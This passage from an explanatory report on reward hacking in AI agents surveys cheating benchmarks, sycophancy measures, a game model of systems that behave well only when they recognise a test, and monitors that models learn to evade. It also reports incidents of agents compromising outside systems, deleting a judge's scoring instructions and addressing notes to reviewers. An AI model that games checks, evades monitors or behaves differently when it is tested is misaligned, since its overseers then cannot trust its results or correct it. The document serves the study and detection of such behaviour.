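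Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Even Opus 5.5 cheated on 62 percent of the mathematical research tasks, though never in five of the other categories. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent when the researchers moved it from its provider's agent software to a general-purpose alternative.

Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. The agent may not have found them. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and partly because they acted on fewer of the clues they did find.

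One of their categories, sycophancy, resembles the leak-share test. They ask an agent for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a user who has stated a view, and divide the change in its estimate by the largest change possible in that direction. If the estimate rises from 60 to 70 percent for an optimistic user, the agent scores 25 percent, because it has moved a quarter of the way to 100. The nine agents scored between 9 and 35 percent. This measures how far a person's views change the agent's answer, but the designer would still have to measure whether agreeing with the person raises the agent's reward.

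*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 older models on multi-step tasks and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 percent of cases. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The share of tasks completed hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

Thaman then made the tasks harder but left the same loopholes open. Successful honest solutions now took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 0 to 1.2 percent means little alone, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. The lobbying example suggests why they rose. If a harder job reduced the score for careful work from 8 to 6.5, lobbying would bring more reward than careful work at any leak share above 1/4 instead of 1/2. A scheme that passes on easy jobs may therefore fail on hard ones.

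Thaman's closest evidence about the effect of training compares two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, then trained mainly on examples, exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, then trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This fits the idea that rewards teach models to exploit loopholes, but the models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

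These benchmarks measure what an agent tends to do, which can differ from what a particular scheme rewards. An agent may behave well under a scheme that rewards influence because it hasn't discovered how to get that reward, or misbehave under a sound scheme because it thinks influence is rewarded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised outside systems partly to satisfy a check that their grader didn't make, though doing so didn't raise their scores. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked. So designers also need to know what an agent believes about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues' contrasting stories can help reveal this.

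An agent might also behave well only because it recognises a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and then decides whether to deploy a second. In one version, the system's payoff is 1 if it is free to misbehave in deployment and does so, and 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy it. Suppose the evaluator deploys any system that passes. A system that can't tell the test from deployment misbehaves with the same probability d in both, so its expected payoff is d(1 − d), which is at most 1/4. A system that can tell them apart passes the test, misbehaves in deployment and gets 1.

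More tests help only against the first system. If it had to pass nine tests, it would do best to misbehave just 10 percent of the time, but the second system would still get 1. Current agents don't seem to be this careful, since Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty. The leak-share test avoids the problem because the designer fixes the work and shifts the scores, so the agent has nothing to fake. If the evaluators are AI systems, though, they might recognise the test and score differently.

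### Penalising what a monitor detects

A designer who finds a leak but can't close it might penalise the agent whenever a monitor detects tampering. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B. In their coding environment, the model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, which it could also pass by cheating. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 percent of the time. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, the expected rewards are:

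- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term for the honest attempt is the penalty from false alarms. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent, the honest attempt earns more reward than cheating only when the monitor catches more than three quarters of the cheating.

The realistic monitors' detection rates fell during training as the model learned to evade them, and most runs ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked at least as well, even when they were less accurate, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. So a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will deter cheating. The REALab agent had earlier learned to tamper without triggering its detector.

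In a medical chat environment where the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, improved monitoring reduced that behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Easier problems also reduced reward hacking. Without a monitor, 60 percent of runs on easy coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with every run on hard ones, probably because honest work earned more reward on the easy problems. But no method that Wong and colleagues tried fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

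A penalty for cheating leaves the incentive to cheat in place and gives the agent a new incentive to escape detection. These experiments can therefore show whether the penalty outweighs the incentive to cheat, but a low rate of cheating doesn't show that the incentive is gone.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

The clearest sign of trouble in a running scheme is that reward rises while an independent measure of quality does not. The measure might come from outside experts who carefully check a small sample of jobs. The designer must not use this measure to train the agent or to choose between versions of it, or the measure will become another score for the agent to influence.

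*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes a rule for systems that improve in rounds: raise a warning when the pass rate rises from one round to the next on training cases but not on held-back cases. In one of its examples, agents that had found a stored answer key passed 100 percent of their cases, although their true ability was 68 percent.

In another, an optimiser was supposed to bring an AI judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It deleted the judge's scoring instructions. The software could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores were. The designer would have needed a different sign here, such as scores that suddenly stopped varying.

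The size of a gap matters more than its existence. In *BAITBENCH*, where a planted shortcut raised the public score but not the held-out one, the median gap in accuracy was 25 percentage points in runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.5 points in the rest. But 69 percent of the runs not judged to be hacking did at least slightly worse on the held-out data. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so the difference between the medians partly reflects how they labelled the runs. Even when the agent changed nothing, Atinafu and Cohen found mismatches between reported and true results in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

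A falling correlation between reward and true performance is another warning sign. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, raise an alarm when it falls more than 0.5 below its expected level, and combine this check with five other detectors. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, about 78 percent of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught about 82 percent of the reward hacking. But a steady correlation does not prove the scheme is safe, because shared noise can keep it high while the agent gains from tampering.

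The designer can also plant cases that no honest agent could pass, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends. A perfect score on those is evidence of cheating.

Some signs that a scheme still rewards influence appear in the agent's work before they appear in any score. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model in training began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model this behavior. In a later review, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its training environments for faults that included reward hacking. Human reviewers had dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

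In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had missed serious misalignment, and that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. A leak share that is acceptable for one model may be too high for its successor, so the designer should repeat the test for each new model, using shifts as large as it could plausibly cause.
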